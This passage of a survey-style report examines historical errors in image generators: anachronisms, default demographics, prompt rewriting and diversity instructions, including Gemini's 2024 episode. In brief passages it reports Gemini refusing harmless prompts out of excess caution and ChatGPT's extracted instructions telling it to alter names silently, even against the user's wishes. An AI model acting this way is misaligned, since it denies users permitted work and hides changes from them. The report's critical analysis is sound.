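HistVis documents patterns in the models' output. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did not search the training data for images that could explain these patterns, and they offer correlations in that data only as a possible explanation. To prove that captions about music cause the headphones, a researcher would have to find those captions, count how many accompany modern pictures, and train a second model on data with a different proportion of such pictures.

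For captions, the training of DALL-E 3 on machine-written descriptions comes closest to such an experiment. Betker and colleagues showed that captions affect how well a generator follows its prompt, but they measured this in general and did not test it on historical periods.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text came out ahead when the test scored the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not match commercial models when they had to write answers freely. Training on material from the period evidently helps a model fit the period but does not replace general ability. The same may hold for image models, but this study concerns text.

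The proposed causes therefore have unequal support. The link between surviving media and period styles is a strong inference, because the styles in the generated images change at the same points in history as the media did. The link between activity words and modern objects is an inference from the severity scores. The influence of re-enactments and film stills is a plausible guess, since nothing in HistVis isolates it.

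### Default faces

The HistVis prompts refer only to "a person", so the pictures also show what kind of person each model generates by default. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić ran the face classifier FairFace on all the pictures and ignored low-confidence results. It counted 930 men and 70 women in SDXL's pictures of the seventeenth century, but 300 men and 700 women in SD3's pictures of the 1950s. All three models showed overwhelmingly white people in the earlier periods and a more varied mix only in recent ones.

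A second classifier, DeepFace, agreed with FairFace on gender for 96% of a sample of 5,000 pictures and on race for 91%. This agreement makes random error unlikely but does not rule out shared mistakes, since many of the pictures were engravings and paintings, which both classifiers could misread.

To decide whether these faces were wrong, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić needed to know who did these things in each period. They asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentages by gender and race for every activity and period. For each group $d$ they then calculated how far the model exceeded the estimate:

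$$\text{Over}_d = \max\left(0,\; P_d^{\text{model}} - \hat{P}_d^{\text{GPT-4o}}\right)$$

If GPT-4o estimated that 30% of the people should be white and 90% of the generated faces were, white people would be overrepresented by 60 percentage points. Underrepresentation is the number of percentage points by which a group's generated share falls below the estimate.

By this measure, FLUX.1 overrepresented white people in all 20 categories of activity, by between 19 points for urban life and 68 for art. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić write that it also tends to overrepresent men, even in cooking, where GPT-4o predicted mostly women until the twentieth century. But their table of averages shows women more overrepresented than men in 16 of the 20 categories, with cooking among the four exceptions. The text and the table may cover different periods, and it is unclear which way FLUX.1's gender error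 runs overall.

The GPT-4o estimates are only a rough reference, mainly because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked for a worldwide breakdown and told the model to avoid focusing on any one region. Most people in the seventeenth century lived in Asia, so if a generator depicts "a person cooking in the 17th century" in a Dutch kitchen, it will seem to show far too many white people. That criticism is fair if the prompt refers to people anywhere in the world but weaker if an English-speaking user had Europe in mind, and the prompt does not specify a region.

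The estimates have had little testing. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared them with long-run statistics from Our World in Data for three of the 20 categories, and only from the nineteenth century onwards, because they had nothing to compare for the two centuries before that. No statistics on race were available, so they tested estimates by continent instead. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, but by 17 for Europe and 12.5 for Asia in the nineteenth century.

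Estimates from Llama 3.2 led to nearly the same results, but this is weak confirmation because language models trained on similar text can share misconceptions. None of the models that Underwood and colleagues tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way, even for a century with abundant English-language records.

An error of 17 points could not by itself produce a gap of 60, so white faces are overrepresented relative to a worldwide average. Gaps of five or ten points in either direction may just be errors in the estimate.

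### Whether automatic checkers can be trusted

Developers could use vision-language models to check pictures before users see them if the models could reliably spot anachronisms. AnachroBench and the study of Indian artefacts by Ranjan and colleagues both test how well such models interpret historical pictures, but not how well generators make them.

AnachroBench uses 45 kinds of modern objects, most often golf carts, jeeps, jet planes and helicopters. Google's Gemini models chose a suitable object for each old photograph and inserted it, and two human reviewers had to approve every result.

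To test whether the models rejected the altered photographs simply because they had been edited, Park and colleagues made 572 more pictures in the same way with objects that did belong to the period. The four commercial models accepted 84% to nearly 100% of the pictures in which they recognised the object, so editing alone did not explain the rejections.

AnachroBench covers all three checkers from HistVis, and Ranjan and colleagues tested two of them. The first column of figures below shows the range across eight countries. The second shows the share of altered scenes that a model rejected after recognising the inserted object. The last shows the share of questions about Indian artefacts answered correctly.

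| Checker | Answers correctly whether the object is there | Then rejects the scene | Indian artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79–92% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70–82% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88–96% | 23% | not tested |

In most countries, Llama was the best of all 18 models at finding the object, but it then accepted more than three-quarters of the scenes. Asking Llama whether a picture suited its period would therefore have seriously undermined HistVis. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić mostly asked narrower questions, such as whether the person was wearing headphones, and GPT-4o decided in advance which objects did not belong. Their procedure therefore relies mainly on finding objects, which all three checkers do fairly well.

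The HistVis procedure still depends partly on judgements about the period, because some of its questions ask about "modern clothing" or "modern surroundings". The three checkers disagreed mostly over clothing and backgrounds, and clothing was also the anachronism they reported most often. The counts of headphones and smartphones therefore deserve more trust than the counts of modern dress. The procedure also misses any anachronism that GPT-4o did not list.

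A further experiment by Park and colleagues supports the idea of supplying the dates separately. They added a note to 84 difficult pairs of photographs, naming the object and saying when it was invented or adopted. With the note, GPT-4o judged 93% of the pairs correctly, up from 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73% to 92%, but Llama stayed at 5%. The note may have helped by providing a missing fact or simply by drawing attention to the object, and the experiment cannot show which. The second explanation has some support from a test in which six models had to give evidence for their verdicts on these pairs. They mentioned the object in 94% of their correct answers and only 9% of their wrong ones.

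Ranjan and colleagues set a harder task, since their pictures contain no jeep or helicopter to reveal the date. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about 1,600 artefacts, 100 for each of six question types. The best of ten models, GPT-5.2, answered 59% correctly, compared with 13% for guessing. It did very well on materials and badly on chronological order. It matched an artefact to its period 65% of the time, but identified which three of five artefacts shared a period only 45% of the time.

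The models tended to treat worn objects as older. GPT-5.2, for example, placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a weathered sculpture from a much later period. The models also grouped terracotta pieces together regardless of date. When visual details were unclear, they tended to date objects too late, and Ranjan and colleagues suggest this may come from training data with more recent and better-documented artefacts. The models appear to be better at recalling written facts, such as when a material became available, than at dating a style from its appearance.

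A developer using such a checker would do best to ask about specific objects and supply their dates, since a general verdict that a scene "looks right for 1750" is much less useful. AnachroBench probably understates the difficulty, because its objects are wrong by years or decades and Park and colleagues left out subtler cases, such as an object that had reached one country but not another. Models newer than those tested in the two studies may do better. Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models could usually recognise the weaknesses in their own written answers about the past, so checking may catch errors that the same model makes when it generates.

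### Period detail in newer generators

All three generators in HistVis date from 2023 or 2024. *Qwen-Image-Bench*, from May 2026, covers 18 later ones, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Each model made pictures for 1,000 prompts, and an automatic judge graded them on 56 features, including "temporal characteristics", which concerns period detail. A picture receives 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent, and a model's score is the average.

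With Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 69.6 for period detail. FLUX 2 Max and FLUX 2 Pro, later models from the maker of FLUX.1, scored about 58, and Qwen Image and GLM Image about 46. On this scale, an average of 46 means that nearly a quarter of the pictures failed, or more if any were excellent. GPT Image 2 could have failed on anywhere from none to 30% of its pictures, so its score doesn't show how often a user would get a wrong one.

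The judge learned from the ratings of 80 art academy graduates with backgrounds in photography, directing and fine art, not from historians. Its ranking of the models on real-world fidelity, a broad category that includes period detail, correlated closely with that of human experts (0.92). But those experts judged the images as professional image-makers, who may notice a car in a medieval street but miss a doublet fifty years out of date. The test also comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the ranking, although its best model placed fifth.

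The same test separately scores how accurately a picture shows real objects of any period. GPT Image 2 had the highest score, at only 41.9, which means at least 30% of its relevant pictures failed. A convincing picture of an eighteenth-century workshop depends on this accuracy, because much of the evidence of the workshop's date is in the shape of the tools.

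## Automatic rewriting of the user's prompt

The generators in HistVis received the prompts exactly as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić wrote them. In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the prompt first. This rewriting can prevent a historical error or introduce a new one.

### Four jobs in one step

When ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3, it did four jobs at once. The first was adding detail. Microsoft offered DALL-E 3 to developers, and its *Prompt transformation* gives the example of a prompt for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, to which the rewrite added a sunset, Mount Rainier and the Space Needle. These details suit a picture of Seattle today, but the Space Needle would be an anachronism in a picture of the city in 1920, because it opened in 1962.

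The second job was to specify people's traits, such as race and gender, where the original prompt left them open. The third was to remove names and brands. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives examples in which Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" and Nelson Mandela "a well-respected elderly black politician". Removing names makes it harder to fake pictures of real people, but a request for a historical person usually depends on the name. Without it, the prompt no longer identifies the person, although an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced that person's face anyway.

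The fourth job of rewriting was to enforce policy. Microsoft's rewriting included guidance against copyrighted characters, hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Rewriting a request for a 1916 battlefield could therefore remove the dead and wounded, making the picture less accurate.

### Why generators work better with long prompts

DALL-E 3 needed long prompts because it was trained on long machine-written captions, a method called recaptioning. Betker and colleagues explain that a generator tends to do badly with text unlike the text it trained on. They instructed GPT-4 to make each short prompt "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. In one example, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair, holding a glowing blade in a dark forest. The instructions contain no rule about facts, dates or places.

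"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" tested prompt expansion on DrawBench, a set of prompts that image generators often get wrong. A vision-language model judged whether each picture matched the short original prompt. Expansion raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%, while DALL-E 2 gained only 3.4 percentage points and Stable Diffusion XL 4.2. The larger gain fits the explanation that DALL-E 3 benefits more from long prompts because it was trained on detailed captions, although it differed from the other two models in other ways too.

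These scores are weak evidence of historical accuracy, because the judge was told to ignore objects that the original prompt did not mention. A picture could have counted as correct even if the expansion had put an electric lamp in a surgery of 1850.

Recaptioning also caused some errors in DALL-E 3. The captioning model often invented details, such as the species of a plant in a botanical drawing, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with such specific terms. Names of old garments and tools may have the same problem. A language model can correctly add "frock coat" to a prompt, but the image still depends on what the generator learned to produce for those words.

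### How DALL-E 3's rewriting specified people

Before releasing DALL-E 3, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial. The people in the resulting pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when a prompt did not specify their traits. The system card calls this "grounding" the prompt, although ChatGPT did not look up any facts.

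OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting step. They differed in whether ChatGPT had the tuned instructions and whether a second language model rewrote the prompt again. The second model was either GPT-4 or a version of the smaller GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further for the task.

| Second rewriting step | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released version) |
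| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Further-trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The second step helped much more than the tuning. The tuned version without it gained 3.2 points over the untuned one, compared with 16.3 for the best combination. OpenAI nevertheless released the version without the second step, citing trade-offs between waiting time, performance and user experience.

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of ideal behaviour. OpenAI says they are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of the pictures were fair or accurate. OpenAI's demographic tests measured whether ChatGPT changed the prompts that needed changing, and which races and genders it added. The card has no separate result for historical prompts, so the version with the highest score could have been better or worse at them than the one OpenAI released.

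OpenAI also published some of the failures. In one, ChatGPT was expanding a scene about tiny potato kings. The scene needed no people, but a rule for describing people led ChatGPT to add a Filipino man and a freckled white woman to the crowd of potato citizens.

In another example, OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man in mid-century clothes reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him "Japanese". The word changed the man's ethnicity, but it also changed the blurred park behind him. If a rewriter added "Japanese" to a prompt for a scene in London in 1950, the setting might no longer look like London.

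When a rewriter adds a trait to one person in a prompt, the trait can also appear in other people in the image. In a prompt for a violinist and a guitarist, describing the guitarist as "Asian" also made the violinist look Asian, though the prompt did not specify her race. Describing the guitarist as "African" did not have this effect.

### From a veterinarian to the Constitutional Convention

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the instructions that ChatGPT disclosed when users asked for them. OpenAI did not officially confirm the text, but different accounts received the same one. The instructions required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of "EACH person" in a picture. These choices had to be "grounded in reality"; for example, people in one occupation should not all share a race or gender.

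That rule does little harm to "a veterinarian", but it can ruin "the delegates at the Constitutional Convention of 1787":

1. ChatGPT checks whether the prompt specifies race and gender. Neither prompt contains a word for them. The veterinarian really could be anyone, but the second prompt refers to 55 particular white men.
2. ChatGPT adds the missing traits. The veterinarian might become a Black woman, which is perfectly plausible. A Black woman among the delegates contradicts the record.
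3. The generator receives a prompt that now asks for the error. The better it follows prompts, the more reliably the error appears.
4. The output filter finds no violation of the content policy and lets the picture through.
5. The user sees the wrong delegates and may have no way to tell whether the rewriting or the generator put them there.

Groups are especially prone to errors because each added person is another chance for one. Suppose that a prompt asks for six historical delegates, all of whom were white men, and the rewriter independently makes each one a white man half the time. Each delegate has a 50% chance of being right, but the chance that all six are right is only 1 in 64.

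If a language model has the relevant historical information, the phrase "grounded in reality" could lead it to leave the delegates unchanged. The instructions also required it to keep the prompt's original intent. They forbade changing the origins of fictional characters but did not mention historical groups.

The rule on names could make historical errors more likely. The instructions allowed direct references to artists whose last work was over 100 years old, but had no such exception for politicians or monarchs. Taken literally, they required ChatGPT to replace "President Washington" with an anonymous male politician and then choose his descent. The text does not show how often ChatGPT applied the rules this literally. Google's tuning of Gemini to show a range of people caused the same problem with historical groups, including German soldiers in 1943.

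### Who can see the rewritten prompt

In Microsoft's service, developers could read the rewritten prompt in a field called `revised_prompt`. If it described a Black woman at the convention, they knew the error had come from the rewriting. They could not turn off or customise the rewriting. They could only change the original prompt and try again, and the same prompt could produce a different rewriting each time. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026.

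In contrast, ChatGPT's extracted instructions required it to replace people's names "silently", even if the user had asked it not to change the prompt, and to keep its full descriptions out of its replies.

According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers could turn off prompt rewriting in Imagen, Google's family of image generators. It was on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3, and Google warned that turning it off might reduce quality and make the picture match the prompt less closely. Developers received the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. A historical prompt that lists garments, tools and buildings can easily be longer than that, so developers who wrote the most detailed prompts could not check what the rewriter had changed.

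Google's example also shows that each picture could have its own rewritten prompt. A request for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes produced one description with a tuxedo and another with a black jacket and a "dapper suit". Two pictures can therefore differ because of the rewriting as well as the generator's random noise.

Imagen's rewriter may no longer be in use. According to a third-party programming library's documentation on cljdoc, Google discontinued the Imagen service on 30 June 2026 and replaced it with image generation through Gemini. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) compared DALL-E 3 with a Gemini image model, and only DALL-E 3's service supplied rewritten prompts.

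### Rewriting in current systems

OpenAI's *Image generation* describes two ways developers can now generate images. They can send a prompt directly to an image model, or have a chat model call the image model during a conversation. In the second case, according to OpenAI's instructions for the tool, the chat model automatically revises the prompt, and developers can read the revised version. In OpenAI's example, the original prompt asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and describes both animals as cute and friendly. OpenAI says the revision is meant to improve performance and does not mention adding race or gender.

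A model that receives a prompt directly may still go beyond the user's words. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a "complexity" setting, high by default, that controls how much the model plans before it produces the picture. In a test with a football team celebrating a victory, the model put a large banner in front of the players at the low setting and in the stands at the high setting. The model does not provide a summary of its reasoning, so developers cannot read its plan as they can read a revised prompt.

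The guide recommends naming the place and date in a historical prompt, giving the example of a crowd in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969, during the Woodstock festival. The model can infer further details from these, but OpenAI tells users to check the clothing, staging and surroundings for historical accuracy.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, handle prompts in several ways. FLUX.2 can write an expanded prompt before generating an image, according to *Aligned but Stereotypical*. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 pass a language model's internal representation of the prompt to the generator without producing new text. SANA adds the same instruction to every prompt and encodes the two together. Even when these systems produce no rewritten prompt to read, anyone who runs them can inspect and change the instructions.

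### How rewriting changes the people in a picture

Rewriting can make people in the present look as if they belong to the past. Alsudais generated pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. One prompt described a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home. The rewritten version described them in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire", preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns.

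The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewritten cooking prompts but 1% of those about working from home. Across all activities, it appeared in half of the prompts that produced pictures with traditional clothing and in 17% of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the word's effect, because cooking prompts often contain it for other reasons, such as describing the food. The Gemini model also showed traditional clothing in 26% of its pictures, compared with 31% for DALL-E 3, so the problem is not specific to DALL-E 3's rewriting.

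Rewriting can also make the people in a set of pictures more alike. *Aligned but Stereotypical* compared short prompts for 256 occupations, such as "a botanist", with versions expanded by a language model. It scored the pictures from 0, for an equal split between demographic groups, to 1, for the greatest possible imbalance. With one vision-language model as the judge, the imbalance increased in all six generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose from 0.773 to 0.861.

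Part of this increase comes from the design of the test. Each occupation had one expanded prompt, which the generator used for all ten pictures. If that prompt described a man in his late forties, the pictures could vary little in age or gender. A product that writes a new expanded prompt for each picture could produce a more varied set.

*Aligned but Stereotypical* also tested the standing instructions in two open-weight models. Removing them reduced the imbalance only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5. When the language models turned their representations of neutral prompts back into text, the traits in that text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that the text determines the picture, because if text and pictures each independently showed men 80% of the time, they would agree on gender 68% of the time.

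A general instruction to be fair increased the imbalance score on the short occupation prompts from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA 1.5. FairPro worked better, reducing the scores to 0.804 and 0.746 respectively. It has the language model identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and then write new instructions for that prompt alone. It keeps the traits that the user specified and varies the others, which adds about 1.6 seconds per request.

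Concrete wording also seems to matter. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested four language models as rewriters for Stable Diffusion 3.5, generating a set of four pictures per prompt. With the original prompts, eight sets contained no women and four contained no men. After rewriting, the underrepresented gender was missing from seven sets with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. The more successful rewriters described visible traits, while Llama often failed to turn a good analysis of the likely bias into a useful prompt. A lack of concrete detail may also explain why rewriting the user's prompt barely helped in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, where one rewrite changed "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings".

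Neither study tested whether rewriting harms requests about the past. FairPro's score treats an equal split between groups as ideal, which would be wrong for the delegates of 1787. FairPro's rule of keeping whatever the user specified would keep their depiction accurate only if the language model treated their race and gender as specified by the event.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes another approach, in which the user chooses target proportions, such as equal shares or those of a particular country, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group. If the user asks for a doctor, these prompts might specify light, medium and dark skin. A user could also set the target to match the 1787 convention, but would need to know its make-up or find a source for it, since the paper's experiments use present-day global statistics by default where these are available.

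## Diversity instructions and demographic errors

A diversity instruction is text or tuning that makes a system show people of varied race or gender when the prompt does not specify them. One example was ChatGPT's rule for DALL-E 3, which required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of every person in a picture. Developers adopted such instructions because their models showed a narrow range of people by default. Brookings, a US research institute, quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion in which women were "rarely doctors, lawyers or judges". When OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 on prompts for a single person, such as "a doctor", 86% of the people shown were men and 90% were white.

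The technology newsletter Platformer gives a second reason in *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. A chatbot with users worldwide rarely knows who is asking, so a set of pictures of different people is more likely to include one that suits the user. Neither reason applies to a historical group such as the delegates of 1787.

### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 generator. Within three weeks, users of the social network X were sharing pictures of a Black woman as a founder of the United States and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The news agency AP could not verify the prompts used to make those pictures.

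Reporters at The Verge, a technology site, provided firmer evidence by getting similar results themselves. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a colleague's prompt for a German soldier from 1943 produced what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and received four pictures, apparently of three women of colour and an Asian American man. None of the four could have been a senator of the period, because no woman sat in the Senate until 1922 and no Asian American until 1959, although two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the 1870s.

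The errors were inconsistent. Robertson's prompt for the Founding Fathers returned almost exclusively white men, although Google may already have been making changes by then. Users also complained about whole sets of present-day pictures, reporting that prompts for a Swedish or an American woman returned mostly or only women of colour.

On 21 February, Google acknowledged on X that Gemini was producing inaccurate historical pictures. The next day, it stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people. On 23 February, Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation that gave two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

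Outside evidence supports the first part better than the second. Gemini did refuse to show Robertson "an American president from the 1800s", and it refused AP's requests for pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. But Robertson tested it while Google was rushing to repair the feature, and AP tested it after the pause, when Gemini was not supposed to show people at all. These refusals may have been emergency blocks rather than the gradual drift that Raghavan described.

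AP called the explanation partial. Raghavan did not discuss any particular picture, publish the wording of an instruction, or say how often the errors occurred or which part of the system Google had tuned. Platformer attributed the pictures to the rewriting of users' prompts. In Robertson's test, Gemini introduced its pictures as "diverse US senators" although the prompt did not contain the word "diverse", which fits that account. Google could also have tuned Imagen 2 itself. Fixing a tuned model requires further training, whereas a company can edit a written instruction in minutes.

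Google's leaders accepted the blame. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a letter to staff (Fortune, 2024). Co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing in a video that Fortune also covered. His explanation is plausible, since testing prompts about a few well-known historical groups would have exposed the problem before launch.

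Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people at the end of August 2024 with a new generator, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles", but gives no test results and does not explain how the system now handles historical groups. It also states that Gemini will not generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, which prevents some errors about named figures. Free users began to get the feature in early 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

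### Similar results from Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator, Imagine, had the same problem. A week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) described tests of Imagine in Instagram and Facebook messages. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. Imagine refused the prompt "pope", but produced Black popes when asked for a group of popes.

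In Axios' test of Meta's system, the prompt "Professional American football players" produced only women. Raghavan had used football players as an example of a subject for which users might want to see a range of people, and an all-female set doesn't provide that range. The result suggests that Meta's system sometimes replaced one default with its opposite.

A few days later, PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported more accurate results from the same prompts. Meta may have changed an instruction over the weekend, but a few better pictures are only weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

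Adobe's Firefly is the more informative case because Adobe trained it on different data, namely stock images, openly licensed work and public-domain material. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that it still produced images of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the Constitutional Convention. Models without diversity instructions tend to depict the past with too many white people, so the opposite error in models from companies with different training data suggests that the diversity measures were the cause. In its statement, Adobe did not confirm how its system worked, but called the images "inadvertently off base" and said that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of real or historical events.

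Firefly also changed traits that the user had specified. When Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, one of the four pictures matched, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. An Adobe customer had reported nearly the same problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini episode. A diversity instruction should apply only to traits the prompt doesn't specify. This failure is clearer than the one with the soldiers because avoiding it requires no knowledge of history.

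### Measuring the effect with DoFaiR

Reporters' tests show that such errors occurred, but not how often. Wan and colleagues built a test called DoFaiR to measure them systematically. They used it on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but could not include Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate images of people.

DoFaiR has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names an event and a role, such as the delegates at a convention, and lists which groups took part and which was the largest. GPT-4o generated the events and roles from combinations of period, culture and majority group. It also labeled the groups using Wikipedia, and these labels serve as the answer key, though annotators checked them for only 130 records. For each record, the image generator received a prompt for an image "depicting faces of the representative people" in that role, and the face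 classifier FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

Wan and colleagues then repeated the prompts with two diversity instructions from earlier research. In one, they asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". In the other, they added "if all individuals can be" such a participant, irrespective of gender, skin colour or race.

Their most direct measure of demographic factuality is accuracy on the groups involved. For race, it asks of each of the seven groups whether the picture was right to include it or right to leave it out:

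$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups rightly shown} + \text{groups rightly absent}}{7}$$

DALL-E 3 averaged 64.9% on this measure with no added instruction and about 56.5% with either instruction, an increase from 2.5 to 3.0 wrong groups out of seven. Stable Diffusion fell less, from about 64% to 61% with one instruction and 59% with the other. The instructions therefore increased the error, but most of it was present without them.

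Several things could explain the low starting point. DALL-E 3's service automatically rewrote prompts, so even plain prompts may have reached the generator with descents added. This cannot be the main reason, because Stable Diffusion did about as badly without such rewriting. The face classifier probably contributed, since one misclassified face is enough to add a group to the results. Suppose a picture shows six white men and the classifier has an independent 90% chance of classifying each face correctly. It will label all six faces as white in about 53% of such pictures. The generators account for the rest of the gap, as they may not have learned who took part in less famous events.

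The measure needs careful interpretation because it counts groups rather than people. If everyone at an event was white, a picture showing only Black people gets two of the seven groups wrong, one missing and one added, and scores 71%. A picture of ten white people with one Black, one Indian and one East Asian person gets three groups wrong and scores 57%, though most viewers would call the first picture the worse error. DALL-E 3's starting score of 64.9% is lower than the first picture's.

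Accuracy on the dominant (largest) group has the same weakness. A picture whose largest group is entirely wrong again scores 71%, so the scale effectively starts near there. DALL-E 3 scored 77.4% without an instruction and about 72% with one. If every picture and every record had a single largest group, DALL-E 3 would have chosen the right one 21% of the time without an instruction and only 3% of the time with one. Random choice would do better than 3%. More likely, many pictures had ties, since four faces from four different groups leave all four groups tied for largest. The scores can be used to compare conditions, but not to work out how many pictures had the right largest group.

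A third measure compares how many groups appear with how many should. With no instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures contained on average 1.3 more racial groups than they should have. The diversity instructions raised this excess to between 2.0 and 2.2. Wan and colleagues found that the instructions increased racial variety in 54.7% of the race records, and that accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of the total.

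The results for gender are less reliable. For the instruction to show people "from diverse gender groups", the published table gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical scores, to two decimal places, on all four measures. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. This casts doubt on the study's best-known figure, a 181.66% increase in how far the diversity of DALL-E 3's pictures departs from the historical record. That figure is the average of the model's increases for race (about 57%) and gender (about 307%). Half of the gender data comes from the doubtful row, so the figure for race is more reliable.

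### Supplying facts along with the instruction

To reduce these errors without giving up the diversity instruction, Wan and colleagues developed Fact-Augmented Intervention. It adds a statement of who took part to the prompt before the generator receives it. For the delegates of 1787, the process would run as follows:

1. The system takes the request for the delegates together with the instruction to show diverse racial groups.
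2. It obtains facts about their make-up. In one version, a language model states what it remembers. In the other, a search program finds passages in Wikipedia, and a language model interprets them.
3. The language model turns the facts into an instruction for the picture, for instance that all the delegates were white men.
4. The system adds this to the prompt, and DALL-E 3 makes the picture from the combined text.

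They compared both versions with a simpler remedy, telling a language model to "think step by step" before it wrote the prompt. The table shows DALL-E 3's percentage accuracy on the racial groups involved under each of the two diversity instructions.

| What was added to the request | "from diverse racial groups" | "if all individuals can be…" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6 | 56.4 |
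| Instruction and "think step by step" | 64.8 | 62.9 |
| Instruction and recalled facts | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Instruction and retrieved facts | 68.6 | 69.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the loss but no more. Wan and colleagues explain that the reasoning was not aimed specifically at factual accuracy. In some cases, the language model correctly noted that only men had taken part in an event, then considered the diversity instruction and planned how to include women anyway. Fact-Augmented Intervention instead includes such facts in the instructions for the image.

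Recalled facts gave mixed results and did worse than step-by-step reasoning under the second instruction. Retrieved facts did best under both instructions and raised accuracy above its starting point. They also reduced the surplus of racial groups to about one per picture, compared with 1.3 when DALL-E 3 received no diversity instruction.

This advantage is partly built into the test. The method searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that Wan and colleagues used to create the answer key, and a language model then interpreted the results. If a passage was misleading, the picture and the key could both be wrong and still agree. A fairer comparison would use an answer key from historians or other independent sources. Even with the advantage, an accuracy of 69% means that more than two of the seven groups are wrong in the average picture, though face classifier errors account for an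 unknown share.

The method also requires extra calls to a language model for every request and a generator that can follow long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed to make meaningful pictures from the longer prompts, so all the results for added facts come from DALL-E 3.

### Applying diversity only where it fits

Accuracy for the delegates fell as far with the second instruction as with the unconditional wording, even though the second begins with "if" and its condition, that anyone could have been a delegate, was false in 1787. A condition in the text evidently has little effect unless some part of the system checks whether it holds.

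In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) used a language model for that check. Before generating an image, they had Llama 3 complete a sentence about the subject, such as "The face of a pope is that of a … person from … descent", with every gender and descent that applied. They ran this several times and kept the majority answer, because answers could vary by chance. The system varied the gender if the answer included both men and women, as it might for a chief executive, and left it alone if the answer included only men, as it might for a pope. It then applied the result either by steering the image generator or by writing the traits into the prompt.

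The test used DivBench, a set of 60 subjects. Twenty, such as "farmer", should show a full range of people. Another 20 have a fixed gender, such as "nun", and 20 have a fixed race, such as "samurai". Every generator made 100 pictures of each subject, and a vision-language model labelled the people in them. The first score is the share of the groups shown that were correct for the subject, which falls if a system adds women to a set of popes. The second is the share of the expected groups that appeared, which falls if a system makes every farmer a white man.

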